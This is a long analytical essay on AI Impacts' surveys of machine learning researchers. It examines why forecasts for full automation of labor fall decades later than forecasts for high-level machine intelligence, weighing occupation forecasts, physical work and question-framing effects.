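The pooled curve can suggest more agreement than exists. It rises from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103, and those 55 years are a shorter span than in either of the published curves, partly because taking the median always produces a more concentrated forecast. The middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. In *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, an online discussion of the pooled forecast, readers took the 100% to mean that a quarter of the experts are absurdly overconfident. Some may be, but the 100% comes from the fitted curves. Nobody gave a probability for 2103, which is 30 years beyond the last horizon in the fixed-years questions.

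Pooling is reasonable for a journalist who has space for one forecast, but it doesn't help explain the gap, because it averages the gap out.

### The gap in the raw answers

The best check on all this is to skip the curves and look at what people typed. These are the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, in years from each survey. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski:

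| Chance of the event | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | Gap, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 | Gap, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| 50% | 40 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The gap at 50% is 50 years in both surveys, without any curve fitting or averaging. Each date also came 20 years closer between surveys. The exact match is probably partly luck, since people answer in round numbers and medians therefore tend to be round too.

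The fixed-years answers do not give a gap in years, because the median probability of FAOL never gets near 50%, but they also show that respondents expected FAOL later than HLMI. In 2023 the median probability of HLMI was 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. For FAOL it was 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The relative difference was larger in 2016, when the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. That is a factor of a thousand, but a ratio involving such a small number is a poor measure of how far apart the two groups were.

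So the gap exists regardless of the method, and its size at a 50% chance is roughly similar, at 50 years in the raw medians and about 70 in the aggregate. The exact figure of 69 is less reliable, and AI Impacts itself advises treating its forecasts as rough estimates.

At a 10% chance, the gap between HLMI and FAOL is 10 to 21 years in the three surveys' aggregate curves, but 35 years in the raw medians for both 2016 and 2023. For HLMI, the two methods nearly agree in 2023, at 4 and 5 years after the survey. For FAOL, the aggregate reaches 10% after 14 years, but the median respondent given fixed probabilities said 40 years, and the median respondent given fixed years put the chance within 20 years at only 2%. The published FAOL date of 2037 is therefore much earlier than a typical respondent in either framing would put it. A confident minority's answers are enough to raise the average to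 10% by then.

The raw medians for 2023 look more like FAOL respondents adding several decades to the HLMI date than stretching the whole timescale by a constant multiple, as the aggregate forecast suggests. The gap between FAOL and HLMI is fairly steady, at 35 years for a 10% probability and 50 years for both 50% and 90%. The multiple varies more, with FAOL eight times as far away as HLMI at 10%, three and a half times at 50% and twice at 90%. The 2016 medians fit a fixed delay less well, because their gap doubles between 50% and 90%.

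The 733 years between the two 80% dates mostly reflect how averaging treats a skeptical minority. When respondents in 2023 named the year by which FAOL would have a 90% chance of happening, their median answer was within a century, more than 700 years before the average curve reaches 80%.

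## Which occupations researchers expect to be automated last

The FAOL date depends on the jobs that take longest to automate, no matter how AI Impacts combines the answers. Before asking about FAOL, AI Impacts asked respondents about four named occupations and one of their own choice. Their answers give quite a lot of evidence about which jobs might take longest.

### The four named occupations

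AI Impacts gives these median answers for 2016. Half of the group gave years and the other half gave probabilities:

| Occupation | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
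| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The half of the researchers who gave probabilities ranked the jobs in the same order as the half who gave years. But they put the chance of AI research being automated within 50 years at 10%, while the other half put it at about 50%.

Respondents expected machines to be able to do surgery about twenty years before AI research. Surgeons work with their hands inside living patients, where a mistake can be fatal. AI researchers mostly read, write code and argue about results, which they can do at a computer. If respondents had thought physical work was the hardest to automate, they would probably have expected machines to do AI research first.

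The aggregate forecasts follow the same order. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of automation by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. Their regional figures for AI researchers range from 2096 to 2140.

Grace and colleagues show the 2022 and 2023 dates for jobs only as points on charts. But the 2023 chart lists jobs and tasks together in order of date, and they give the dates of the later tasks in years, so readers can roughly date the jobs near them. Truck driver, for example, comes between two tasks that are both 12 years away. Surgeon comes after the most distant task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which is 27 years away. They also report that the 2023 dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons are later than the 2016 ones, and that the date for AI researchers is earlier.

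| Occupation | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | between 2031 and 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | after surgeon, before 2116 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 2138 | 2116 |

Researchers predicted later automation dates for all four jobs in 2022 than in 2023, and AI researcher was again last. Truck driver and retail salesperson have switched order since 2016, though their predicted dates were always close.

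In HolonIQ's chart of the 2022 fixed-years answers, *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), truck drivers have a 90% chance of full automation within 50 years, retail salespeople 80% and surgeons about 50%. These figures are close to the 2016 medians. The surgeon figure is the chance that machines could do all of surgeons' work, but the note beside the chart describes it as meaning that they may do half of it.

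Respondents disagreed widely even about the easier jobs. In the raw 2023 answers for retail salespeople, Adamczewski found that the middle half of the fixed-years group put the chance of automation within 20 years between 30% and 90%. The median chance within 50 years was 90%, and more than a quarter of the group were certain it would happen by then. But the job dates hardly depend on which part of the field respondents come from. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues, and the two groups' dates differed by less than half a year for each of the four jobs.

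### A job that takes longer than its tasks

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about several tasks that make up a good part of an AI researcher's work, and the answers make the late date for the occupation look even odder. Respondents gave machines at least an even chance of fine-tuning an open language model unaided by 2028. They put replicating a published machine learning study in 2035. They put the most demanding of these tasks in 2042, which was to take a research question stated in one sentence, run a study on it and write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

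Respondents as a group expected AI researchers to be automated after surgeons, and therefore after 2053. This implies that they expected at least a decade in which machines could produce publishable AI papers on their own but could not replace the people who write them now.

The wording of the questions explains some of this gap. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, whatever the system costs to run, while an occupation counts only when machines do it better and more cheaply than people. Writing a paper that a conference would accept is also easier than doing the work of a good researcher, and in the task someone else has already chosen the question. These differences don't obviously add up to a decade or more, but respondents could hold both views without contradicting themselves.

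It is harder to justify dating the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI, which should include AI research. In the 2016 survey, the median forecasts were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 50% chance of automating AI researchers within 50. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI by 2047, and they now placed the automation of surgeons, as well as AI researchers, after it. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, adds that respondents expected both jobs to be automated later than any of the specific tasks.

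Part of the gap therefore already appears in respondents' answers about specific occupations. That part is small, at least in the 2016 medians, which put the automation of all occupations another 40 years after that of AI researchers. Those 40 years must come from jobs that respondents thought would be harder to automate than any of the four.

### The occupations that respondents named themselves

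The next question asked for an existing occupation that would be "among the final ones to be fully automatable". Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers using O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations, which divides all jobs into 23 broad families. These are the five most common families, with example occupations taken from O*NET, not from the survey answers.

| O*NET family | Answers in 2023 | Occupations in this family |
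|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 | AI researcher, programmer, mathematician |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 | physicist, biologist, economist |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 | surgeon, dentist, nurse |
| Management | 49 | chief executive, legislator |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 | novelist, actor, athlete |

Research jobs dominate the list. The two largest job families contain most of the jobs a scientist might consider science. The true number of research jobs may be higher, because O*NET classifies professors under education.

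None of the manual trades made the top five. Electricians and plumbers belong to construction and extraction; mechanics to installation, maintenance and repair; and factory workers to production. Each of these families got at most 39 answers. But O*NET spreads manual work over so many families that the trades together could still have got more answers than computing. The top five families account for 312 answers, and 774 people answered the FAOL question, so the other families may have got up to about 460.

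The five families include hands-on jobs as well as desk jobs. Surgeons, dentists and nurses work with their hands, as do many biologists and chemists. But healthcare accounted for only 56 of the 312 answers, and most people in computing, mathematics and management work at a desk.

The questionnaire may have influenced the choices, because respondents had just estimated dates for "AI researcher" and "surgeon" and both jobs were fresh in their minds. The job families that contain them came first and third. This can't fully explain the choices, since science, management and the arts also did well without an example. Some respondents may also have named jobs in which the public wants a human, such as politician or actor, although they were instructed to ignore that advantage.

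Of the four jobs that AI Impacts picked, respondents expected AI researcher to be automated last. But when they could name any job in the economy, only about 12% of the FAOL group named one in their own field, computing or mathematics.

### When the last occupation would become automatable

Respondents then dated the occupation they had named. Here are the 2016 medians from AI Impacts in years, next to those for AI researcher and for all occupations:

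| Chance | AI researcher | Occupation among the last | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The middle row contains a contradiction. Machines cannot be able to do all occupations before they can do each one, so for any occupation J and any number of years t,

P(all occupations within t years) ≤ P(J within t years).

The date for all occupations should be at least as late as the date for any single job, but here it is ten years earlier. If everyone had answered both questions consistently, the medians would be consistent too. Either some respondents contradicted themselves, or the medians come from slightly different groups because some people skipped one of the questions.

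This is only weak evidence of confusion, because Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper gives the median for all occupations as 100 years, which removes the contradiction. That figure would also widen the 2016 gap between the raw HLMI and FAOL medians from 50 to 60 years. Only about half of the 97 people in the 2016 FAOL group saw this framing. With so few answers, mostly in round numbers, a small difference in how AI Impacts cleaned the data could move the median from 90 to 100.

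The last two columns are similar despite the ten years between them, and their medians at 10% and 90% are identical. Many respondents probably answered the question about all occupations with a date close to the one they had just given for their hardest job. This is reasonable, since the slowest job determines the date, but the FAOL forecast may then rest heavily on one example that each respondent thought of on the spot and had no particular reason to know much about.

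### Differences between regions

The 2016 respondents disagreed about jobs partly according to where they had taken their first degree. These are the aggregate 50% points from Grace and colleagues, in years from 2016:

| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
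| All occupations (FAOL) | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Respondents educated in Asia expected machines to master surgery in 31 years and AI research in 109. Those educated in North America expected 41 and 124 years. All three regional groups in the survey put AI research well after surgery, so the order is not due to one region's unusual views.

Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those educated in North America in 74, but the two groups were much closer on the automation of AI researchers, which they expected in 109 and 124 years. The Asian group therefore put the automation of their own job 79 years, and the North American group 50 years, after the point when machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people.

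The Asian column also dates the automation of AI researchers (109 years) later than that of all occupations (104 years), which is contradictory because AI researcher is one of those occupations. But if the FAOL group had the same regional mix as the whole sample, each column is based on only 25 to 30 people. A few very late answers about AI research could have produced both this contradiction and the surprisingly early European figure of 80 years.

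### Why researchers put their own job so late

Respondents may have thought that once machines can do AI research, and so build the machines that replace truck drivers and surgeons, they could quickly automate whatever occupations are left. If respondents had reasoned this way, they would have dated the automation of AI researchers shortly before the automation of all occupations.

In the median forecasts from 2016, the automation of all occupations comes 40 years after that of AI researchers, or 50 years using the figure from the 2017 paper. The gap is 51 years in the European forecasts and 45 in the North American ones. The two dates nearly coincide only in the Asian group's forecasts.

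Answers to another question in the survey support the same conclusion. AI Impacts asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. AI Impacts reports that about half of respondents in 2016 thought it unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. Opinion was more evenly split in 2022 and 2023. Some respondents may well have seen AI research as the final step, but the typical answer implies that decades of work would remain after it.

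Self-regard might explain the late date that AI researchers give for their own job, since people like to think that their work needs special talent. The survey did not test this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The many votes for other sciences could reflect a flattering view of research in general, but vanity does not explain the votes for management and healthcare. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for AI researchers also moved earlier by more than the dates for the other three jobs, which would be surprising if people held the belief mainly for comfort.

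A reader commenting on *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests that respondents who choose very distant dates may have a related motive, which is resistance to the thought of AI taking over. Automating every job would amount to that, the reader argues, because it includes automating chief executives and political leaders. The 49 answers in management fit this idea, but they fit just as well with a belief that managing people is hard.

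The simplest explanation is that researchers know how much judgment their job takes beyond what is needed to write a paper. This would explain why they expect machines to write acceptable papers at least a decade before machines can replace researchers. It would also explain the votes for other sciences, which involve the same kind of judgment.

AI researchers know the difficulties of their own work in detail but few of those in surgery, so surgery may look easier to automate than it is. Surgeons might rank the two jobs the other way round for the same reason. AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, so its results cannot show whether AI research is harder to automate or only looks harder to the people who do it.

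Respondents seem to have found the question difficult. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 nearly 10% of those who saw the fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers skipped it, the highest skip rate of any question in the survey. That looks more like uncertainty than a firm conviction that AI research is special.

The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire ends its block on occupations with an optional box where respondents could say which considerations were important in their answers. Grace and colleagues do not report what people wrote there. Of the three explanations, knowledge of the job fits the published answers best. Those answers do not rule out self-regard, but they count against the idea that most respondents saw AI research as the last step before full automation.

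## Whether physical work explains the gap

Perhaps the phrase "machine intelligence" made respondents think only of mental work, while "occupations" brought electricians and nurses to mind. If respondents also expected machines to master mental work long before physical tasks such as wiring a house, the HLMI and FAOL groups were dating different events, and the gap reflects the extra time they expected robots to need.

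### Which occupations are physical

An occupation is physical if its core work requires a body that can touch or move things. It is not physical if a worker who could see, hear, speak and type, but not otherwise touch or move anything, could still do that core work. The body can be a machine, such as a robot arm or a self-driving truck.

An electrician's job is clearly physical. She could explain over the phone why a breaker keeps tripping, but someone else would have to pull the cable. A surgeon's job is physical too, because its core is cutting and stitching, but it also involves deciding whether to operate and what to do when a patient starts bleeding. A machine would need both the dexterity and the judgment, so a late date for automating surgery could reflect doubts about either.

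Truck driving is physical in a different way, because the truck provides most of the machinery and the driver mainly turns a wheel and presses pedals. The hard part for a machine is seeing the road and predicting what other drivers will do. Retail sales is a borderline case, because a website can advise customers and take their money, but someone in a shop has to fetch, fold and shelve the goods.

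So a job can require a body but little physical ability. If physical work explains the gap, the jobs responsible are probably ones like the electrician's, which require skilled manual work in a different setting each time.

### What the explanation assumes

The explanation has three premises:

1. Respondents in the HLMI group took "every task" to mean every mental task.
2. Respondents in the FAOL group took "occupations" to include physical work.
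3. Researchers expect at least some physical work to become automatable many decades after all mental work.

On this account, the HLMI group estimated when machines will be able to do all mental work better and more cheaply than people, while the FAOL group estimated when they will be able to do all mental and physical work that way. The two answers differ only by however much longer the physical work takes. A single physical job that machines can't do until very late is enough to create a large gap, so the explanation is consistent with robots soon driving trucks and folding shirts.

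To explain the gap, the misreading would have to be common. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski reports, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the HLMI respondents who included physical work also averaged 12.3%, then at least a quarter of the HLMI group must have considered only mental work. That minimum assumes that everyone in that quarter was certain machines would master mental work within 20 years. If half of the HLMI group considered only mental work, that half must have given an average probability of 57%.

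### Evidence that respondents read the questions this way

The most direct evidence comes from the January 2024 preprint of the paper on the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues write that, from their experience with testing the questions, people may think of automating occupations, but not tasks, "as including physical manipulation". AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each one means, so the team was in a good position to notice such a misreading.

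Grace and colleagues offer the physical explanation only as a possibility, though. In the same sentence, they suggest another, that people took FAOL to require adoption, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* later did. They leave out both suggestions in the 2025 journal version of the paper, perhaps because they lost confidence in the physical explanation, or perhaps just to shorten the passage.

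The names of the two events also fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had defined HLMI to capture the widely discussed ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI". Respondents who recognized those ideas in the question could easily have pictured a very capable program with no body, whereas "labor" suggests physical work. The FAOL group had also just estimated when the jobs of truck driver and surgeon would be automated, so they had physical jobs in mind however they interpreted "occupation".

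Some of the dates also suggest that physical work helps explain the gap. In 2023, respondents put the automation of surgeons after HLMI, which is inconsistent if "every task" includes surgery. They also put installing the electrical wiring in a house 17 years away, later than all but three of the 39 tasks in the survey. That task was a fairly easy version of the work, because the house is new, with no old wiring to work around, and the cost of the system does not matter. Replacing electricians would mean doing better work for less money, in old houses as well as new ones. Respondents could reasonably have expected that to take much longer than 17 years.

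### The physical tasks in the survey

AI Impacts itself clearly did not limit "tasks" to mental work. Four of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey need a body:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store
- assembling any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialized robotics hardware
- beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets, using a robot with two legs
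- installing the wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and the information a human would get

Someone who had just estimated when a robot could fold laundry would be unlikely to think that tasks are purely mental. But most respondents probably never saw any of these four. As AI Impacts explains, each person got only four tasks from the list. If all the tasks were equally likely to come up, the chance of getting no physical one was

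(35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 64%.

In 2016, respondents probably saw the list of tasks too late for it to affect how they understood "task" in the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI near the start of that survey and about the tasks later, and the gap was already 77 years. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so more people may have seen the tasks first that year. The list is still better evidence of what AI Impacts meant by "task" than of what respondents understood by it.

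The dates for these tasks are a more direct test of the explanation, which requires that researchers expect physical work to take much longer than mental work. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, including the laundry, LEGO and race tasks. Of the six they expected to take longer, only wiring a house is physical. The other five are working out the equations that govern a virtual world, replicating a machine learning study, running and writing up a new one, proving publishable theorems, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

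The forecasts for named occupations show no simple divide between physical and mental work either, since respondents expected machines to replace truck drivers early and AI researchers late. The hardest physical jobs could still be automated very late. A surgeon repairing a damaged artery has neither the rigid parts nor the instructions that come with a LEGO set. But if researchers believed that physical work in general would lag decades behind mental work, they probably would not have predicted that machines would do three of the four physical tasks within ten years and take longer than that to do five mental ones.

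### Mental work that also comes after HLMI

Respondents dated the automation of AI researchers even later than that of surgeons, although AI research is not physical work. The late date for surgeons therefore does not show that the HLMI group left out physical work, because the same reasoning would imply that they left out AI research too. Someone who reads "every task" as "every mental task" still has to include AI research, so even on that reading HLMI cannot arrive before machines can replace AI researchers.

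Physical work therefore cannot explain the part of the gap that lies between the HLMI date and the date for AI researchers. It can explain at most what comes after that. The 2016 answers, in years from the survey, allow a rough calculation:

| 2016 answers | HLMI | AI researcher | FAOL | Gap | Most that physical work could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, fixed-probabilities framing | 40 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
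| Aggregate, first degree in North America | 74 | 124 | 169 | 95 | 45 |
| Aggregate, first degree in Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 | 74 | 0 |

Physical work could explain up to 50 of the 60 years in the gap, based on the raw medians and the 2017 paper's FAOL median of 100 years, but none of the gap among respondents educated in Asia. The regional figures for AI researchers and FAOL come from small groups, so they are weak evidence.

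In 2023, respondents put the automation of AI researchers between 2053 and 2116, so physical work could explain up to about 60 of the 69 years. But the mental reading also has a problem in that year. If half of the HLMI group had only mental work in mind, that half would have had to give HLMI a 57% chance by 2043 on average. The FAOL group did not expect even AI research, one kind of mental work, to have a 50% chance of being automated until at least ten years later.

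The HLMI group may well have taken "task" to mean something both mental and narrow, and so left out much of what AI researchers do, as a defender of the physical-work explanation could argue. In that case, the narrowness explains this part of the gap, and the absence of a body adds nothing to the explanation.

### How long after HLMI machines would master every profession

Another survey question gives a rough idea of how long a delay respondents expected. AI Impacts asked some people to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely machines were to become "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median probabilities from the 282 people who answered in 2023 were 10% and 60%. In 2016 the medians were 10% and 50%.

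If these respondents thought of HLMI as purely mental and of professions as including physical ones, their answers cover both the time robots need to catch up and the time it takes to go from better than humans to vastly better. At least half of the 2023 group thought thirty years would probably be enough for both.

A gamma curve through the 2023 medians for the delay after HLMI reaches 50% at about 21 years. If this delay is independent of the wait for HLMI, combining the curve with one fitted to that year's median HLMI answers puts the mastery of all professions about 49 years away, or 29 years after HLMI. Physical work would therefore explain at most about three fifths of the 50-year gap between the raw medians, even if everyone in the HLMI group was thinking only of mental work.

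This limit depends on whether respondents counted physical jobs as professions. "Profession" suggests a lawyer or a doctor more than a roofer, and the question uses the phrase "machine intelligence" again, so some respondents may have thought it was only about mental work too. But surgeons are professionals, and under this explanation, surgery has to count as physical work.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

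The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys provide a better test. Many researchers revised their forecasts over those fourteen months. They had more reason to revise them for mental work than for physical work, because the new systems Grace and colleagues list from 2023, such as GPT-4, Bard and Claude, all work mainly with language.

If the hardest physical jobs determine the FAOL date, then B is later than M and max(M, B) equals B. The FAOL date should then move only as much as the date for physical work. The table shows how many years closer the 50% point came for selected items. The figures are from Grace and colleagues, who compared the two years among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing.

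| Item | Needs a body? | Years closer in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations (FAOL) | some do | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| Occupation among the last | some do | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| AI researcher | no | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | depends on the reading | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | no | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Surgeon | yes | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
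| Win a 5 km race on two legs | yes | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Retail salesperson | partly | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Fold laundry | yes | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Prove publishable theorems | no | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Truck driver | yes | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assemble LEGO | yes | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |

These are differences between trimmed means, which are averages that exclude the most extreme answers at both ends, so a few answers of "never" have little effect. Because the surveys were about a year apart, someone who still expected the same calendar date would give an answer about one year shorter in the second survey. After allowing for this, the expected dates for laundry, truck drivers and LEGO did not get any earlier.

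The FAOL date came 37.5 years closer, while none of the dates for physical jobs and tasks came more than six years closer. The date for surgeons moved the most of these, and the interval for that shift barely excludes zero. The dates for AI researchers and for the occupations that respondents named themselves moved more. The FAOL date therefore moved much more like the date for a desk job than like the date for any physical job or task in the survey.

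The gap in the aggregate forecasts also shrank by a third, although researchers barely changed their views about robots over the same period. Their view of physical work therefore probably did not account for that third of the gap.

### How a defender could reply

The forecast for FAOL moved closer by about 32 years more than the forecast for surgeons. If the errors in the two shifts are independent, the interval for this difference is roughly 7 to 57 years. The same people dated surgeons and all occupations, so the errors are probably related and this interval is only approximate. Some doubt remains because FAOL might have come only 13 years closer and surgeon almost 12, but both shifts would have to be at the edge of their intervals at once.

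A defender could also reasonably object that LEGO and laundry are poor stand-ins for physical work, because hardly any of the tasks' forecast dates moved much. The dates for the three physical tasks in both surveys came 1.3 years closer on average, and those for the other 29 came 1.7 years closer. The date for theorem proving did not move either, but that doesn't show that the FAOL date has nothing to do with mental work. The tasks are therefore weaker evidence than the occupations, where the date for AI researcher came closer by about 16 years more than the date for surgeon.

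Distant dates also have more room to move, so it may be fairer to compare proportions. In the aggregate forecasts, FAOL went from 142 years away to 93, a fall of about 35%. Truck drivers were about 12 years from automation in 2023. A 35% fall to that point would have been about six years, but the upper end of the interval for the change is 2.4. Surgeons were more than 30 years away, and a 35% fall would have been at least 16 years, compared with an upper end of 11.6. This comparison is rough because it mixes aggregate dates with trimmed means from one framing. The fixed-probabilities dates alone would probably be earlier, which would make the expected falls smaller. Even so, the dates for physical jobs seem to have moved less than the FAOL date in proportion as well as in years.

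The expected time until HLMI fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24, which is almost the same proportion as for FAOL. Both groups seem to have shortened their forecasts because they became more optimistic about AI in general. If the FAOL group had been thinking mainly about robots, such similar drops would be a strange coincidence.

The survey may also have missed the physical jobs that matter. AI Impacts asked about house wiring only in 2023, so there is no way to tell whether the forecast date for it has changed. It did not ask about plumbers, nurses or care workers. The dates for those jobs could have moved decades closer while the dates for truck driving and assembling LEGO stayed the same, though it is hard to see why chatbots would have made researchers so much more optimistic about automating plumbing than surgery.

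The best answer is that AI researchers build the robots. A respondent might think that nobody will automate plumbing until machines can do AI research, and that robots will then need several more decades. On this view, ChatGPT led respondents to expect automated research sooner, and so automated plumbing sooner too. The date for surgery hardly moved because respondents expected human researchers to automate it before machines could do AI research. This explains the pattern in the table quite well, including about 22 of the 37.5 years by which the FAOL date moved.

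But the idea that plumbing can't be automated until AI research has been is hard to reconcile with such a long gap. If robotics depends that much on automated research, one would expect automated research to speed it up considerably, and plumbers should not keep their jobs several decades longer than AI researchers. If automated research speeds up robotics only a little, there is no obvious reason why automating plumbing would depend on it. Some respondents may have thought that automated research is necessary but that the robots would still take a long time to build and test.

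### How much of the gap physical work can carry

The answers about professions suggest that physical work explains at most about 30 of the 50 years between the raw medians in 2023. It would explain that much only if everyone in the HLMI group left out physical work and robots accounted for all of the expected delay. Neither seems likely. The HLMI definition refers to "every task" and to "human workers", and some respondents probably read it carefully enough to include physical work such as plumbing.

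If half of the group left out physical work, it could explain at most roughly 15 years of the gap. Some of that delay would also be the time machines take to go from better than humans to vastly better, which is unrelated to physical work. A reasonable guess is that physical work accounts for 5 to 15 of the 50 years. The true figure could be close to zero, because nobody knows what share of respondents left out physical work. The only evidence is the preprint's brief remark about question testing.

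It could also be higher if most of the last occupations that respondents named were manual trades. The published counts don't rule that out, but the predicted automation of those occupations came 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which would be surprising if most were trades such as plumbing.

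## Whether the form of the questions explains the gap

If physical work accounts for only 5 to 15 of the 50 years between the raw medians, most of the gap still needs another explanation. Some of it may come from the way AI Impacts asked the questions. The HLMI group answered one direct question. The FAOL group first answered several questions about jobs, then estimated the date of an event whose name sounds economic. Unlike the HLMI group, it was not told to assume that science continues undisturbed.

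### How far wording alone can move a date

The survey's best-measured framing effect comes from whether respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for years, or given fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, respondents who answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

The effect already appeared in 2016. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts had already seen the same pattern when it tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the effect is not unique to AI researchers.

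This effect cannot have caused the gap, since about half of each group had each framing, but it shows how much wording can matter. Changing the framing doubled the expected wait for HLMI, even though the event was the same. In the aggregate forecasts, FAOL is about four times as far away as HLMI (93 years against 24), so two other effects of that size, multiplied together, would be enough to explain the gap. Measured in years, the gap of 69 is about four times the 17-year framing effect. Wording would have to matter considerably more here than in the case that AI Impacts measured cleanly, though not absurdly more.

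### The run of specific jobs

AI Impacts blamed the job questions when it first reported the 2016 results, writing that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". The medians from the fixed-years framing show how much:

| Median answer, 2016 | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Last horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1% | 10% | 30% (40 years) |
| Occupation among the last | 0% | 0% | 3.5% (50 years) |
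| FAOL | 0% | 0.01% | 3% (50 years) |

The 0.01% comes from about 50 people and is best read as "practically no chance". The last column is more informative, because the FAOL group was asked about a period ten years longer and still gave a tenth of the other group's probability.

Psychologists have studied two effects that could be at work.

#### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number they have just considered. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. When the wheel stopped on 10, the median estimate was 25%. When it stopped on 65, the median was 45%. Paying people for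 accuracy did not reduce the effect.

It is not obvious which way anchoring should push the FAOL answer. In 2016, the median dates for the four named jobs were 10 to 50 years away, which should have pulled the next answer, for an occupation expected to be among the last automated, towards the near future. That answer was 100 years, so anchoring does not explain it.

Once respondents had written down 100 years, anchoring could have kept their FAOL answer close to it. Careful reasoning would also keep the answer close, because full automation cannot come before the slowest job is automated. A careful respondent would even add some time, in case a job they had not thought of turned out to be harder to automate. People who adjust too little would leave out this extra time and give a FAOL date that is too early.

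Anchoring may have had more effect on the HLMI answers. The 1974 paper also describes bets on events that require several things to go right. Many people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They started from the 90% and did not adjust enough for the seven draws. HLMI similarly requires success at every task. A respondent who starts from the date for a typical task, and adjusts too little for the thousands of others, will date HLMI too early.

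#### Spelling out a category

People also tend to give a category more probability when they see its parts listed, because they don't give the parts their full weight until then. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. Judging unnatural causes separately raised their total from 32% to 53%.

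FAOL respondents have just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and one very hard job of their own choosing, so they have in mind specific jobs that machines might still be unable to do. HLMI respondents have to think of such jobs unprompted. Spelling out these ways that full automation could fail should therefore make respondents think failure is more likely, and lead them to give a later date for FAOL.

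The size of the gap also roughly fits this explanation. In 2023, the HLMI group gave a mean chance of 65.3% that machines would still fall short in 20 years, and the FAOL group gave 87.7%, which is 1.34 times as high. The students' answers rose by a factor of 1.26 for natural causes and 1.66 for unnatural ones. This comparison favors the explanation, because the students' figures came from adding up separate estimates, which usually produces a larger effect than making one overall judgment with a list in mind, as the FAOL group did.

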